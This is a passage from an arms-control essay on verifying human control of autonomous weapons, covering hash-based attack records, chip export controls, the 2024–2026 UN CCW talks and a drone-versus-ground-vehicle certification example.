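Physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann gave up on proving in advance that a weapon can't attack by itself. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking afterwards that a person had ordered each attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, sets out how this would work:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon keeps its own record of the moment it fired.
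2. A "glass box", a sealed device whose design everyone knows, stores a hash of each record with the time. The army keeps the records themselves.
3. The station sends its hash to the weapon straight after the attack, and the weapon's glass box stores it. This shows that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure channel.
5. Months later, it asks for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because they looked suspicious. If the army has altered anything, the hashes won't match.

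A weapon that destroys itself would send its data to the station just before the attack. Suspicious signs would include reactions too quick for a person and more separate groups of drones than the available operators could control.

The scheme needs no compute limit, which is a considerable advantage, and the hashes reveal nothing to an enemy. But Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. A video of hands on the controls can't show whether the operator thought about the target or just approved whatever the software proposed. An army could also leave some weapons unregistered. Altmann says ways of cheating still need systematic study.

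Jamming is the larger obstacle. The scheme uses a working link as evidence of human control, so a drone that finishes its attack after losing contact looks the same as an autonomous one, even if a pilot picked the target. With Ukraine's guidance modules, a pilot picks the target and the drone can finish the attack without a link. A treaty could allow a record of the pilot's choice from before the link failed as evidence, but that record would not show whether the drone changed targets in the last few hundred metres.

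### Export controls

Governments can also try to control who gets the hardware. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that efforts to detect misuse have focused on hardware because software spreads easily, and that American chip controls have mostly targeted Russia and China.

The controls on AI chips are aimed at data centres. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department set its thresholds with a score called total processing performance:

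score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The calculation leaves out the gain from sparsity. A chip that scored 4,800 or more came under the controls whatever its purpose, while lower thresholds applied only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. An H100 scores about 15,800, a Jetson T5000 about 4,140, and an Orin NX 16GB at most 630. Both Jetson modules score below 4,800 and Nvidia markets them for robots, so neither met the thresholds. The score also ignores memory, which limits the size of planner a machine can run more than arithmetic speed does.

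Russia faces much broader rules. Since February 2022 the United States has required a licence to send it almost any controlled electronics, including ordinary computer parts, and its policy has been to refuse those licences. Investigators have still kept finding Jetson modules in Russian weapons.

This can happen through resale. A distributor legally sells modules to a company in a third country, which sells them on, and an order for a few hundred looks like any robot maker's. Russia was reportedly launching up to 50 of one type of drone a day, or about 18,000 a year, and that many modules the size of an Orin NX would fill little more than half a cubic metre. Controls probably raise the price and slow deliveries, but they can't keep such a small cargo out.

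Aarne and Petrie describe a stricter system for the most powerful chips, with inspectors in factories, a register of chips and a security processor that enforces agreed rules. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape it, but argue that this matters little for governing the largest models. It matters a great deal for drones, because one unregistered module is enough for a weapon. An army would also hesitate to use drones whose chips had a lock that a rival had helped to design. Aarne and Petrie warn that a flaw in such a lock could let one bloc restrict another's chips.

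### The UN talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* describes growing support for banning weapons that can't be used in compliance with the laws of war and restricting the rest, though states disagree about which weapons belong in each category.

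The drafts define the weapons by what they do. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. It mentions neither computing hardware nor outside inspection. Each state would review any modification to its own weapons that significantly affects how they select targets. States should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

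The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It did not propose a hardware limit or inspections.

A traceability requirement is the closest the drafts come to Altmann's records. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that the group had deleted this requirement. According to the ICRC, the July draft again required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

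The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes, including the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Türkiye said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. The United States had refused in March to accept the term "human control" at all, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF.

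On 21 November the review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a proposal by seven countries to start negotiations failed. Governments that can't agree on the words "human control" are unlikely to let rivals inspect the inside of their drones soon.

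### Whether partial checks are worth having

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that inspectors have no measurement for AI comparable to the neutron emissions they used to tell missile types apart under the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Altmann likewise calls advance checks "virtually impossible" because an army could upload different software as soon as the inspectors left. Politics may be a bigger barrier than technology. Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification depends on rivals trusting each other while both are highly vulnerable, as they did from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism collapsed.

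Optimists can point to arms bans that work without compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann note that countries regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, and argue that a militarily useful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing, which is hard to hide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they have the will. Baker had thousands of specialised chips in mind, however, and those are far easier to find than drones.

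Mittelsteadt borrows a test from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who thought verification good enough if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Suppose an army wants to fit larger computing modules to 10,000 drones. If each swap took ten minutes, 20 technicians would need about ten days, and the modules would cost $10 million at the July 2026 price of an Orin NX. Yearly inspections would miss the work in progress, though suppliers or intelligence services might notice an order that large. Giving the same drones software that chooses its own targets requires only copying a file, so there would be no purchase to notice. Partial checks on hardware could therefore give some warning of drones with better planners, but almost none of autonomous engagement.

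### A drone and a ground vehicle

Take a cheap attack drone with an 8 GB module and no radio, and an armed ground vehicle with a 128 GB Jetson T5000 and a satellite link. Assume, as before, that competent planning currently needs a 60 GB model.

| Claim | Drone: 8 GB, no radio | Vehicle: 128 GB, satellite link |
|---|---|---|
| Its computer can't hold the planner | Yes, for 14–23 months if nobody changes the module | No, the planner already fits |
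| No remote model is helping it | Yes after launch, if the seals are intact | No |
| It runs the approved software | Only at the inspection | At each report over the link |
| A person ordered the attack | Only what someone recorded before launch | Yes, from records afterwards |
| It can't choose targets itself | No | No |

The drone's 14 to 23 months are calculated from the same halving times as before. About 4 GB of its memory is free, so the planner would have to shrink to a fifteenth of its size. But the socket also accepts a 16 GB module, which would cut the margin to 8 to 14 months. A careful inspector would certify the drone for the shorter period and check the seals every few weeks, because the module can be swapped in minutes. The certificate would cover only open-ended planning. The drone could still choose a target using a camera and a detector, and nobody could stop it if it had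 no radio.

An inspector could not certify anything about the vehicle's planning, but its data link makes other checks possible. The vehicle could attest to its software every minute and send a hash of each attack's record as the attack happened. It has room for a tamper-resistant case, and security would cost about $500 if it added 10% to the cost of the module. The gun can also have a separate control circuit that accepts commands only from a person's console.

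Each of the vehicle's reports describes only the moment it was sent, so if the vehicle reports once a minute, its software could change in the minute between reports. If an enemy jams the link, the reports stop. A microcontroller could keep the certificate meaningful by locking the gun after, say, five minutes without a report. But the lock would also let the enemy disarm the vehicle by jamming the link, so an army that expected jamming would probably refuse to install it.
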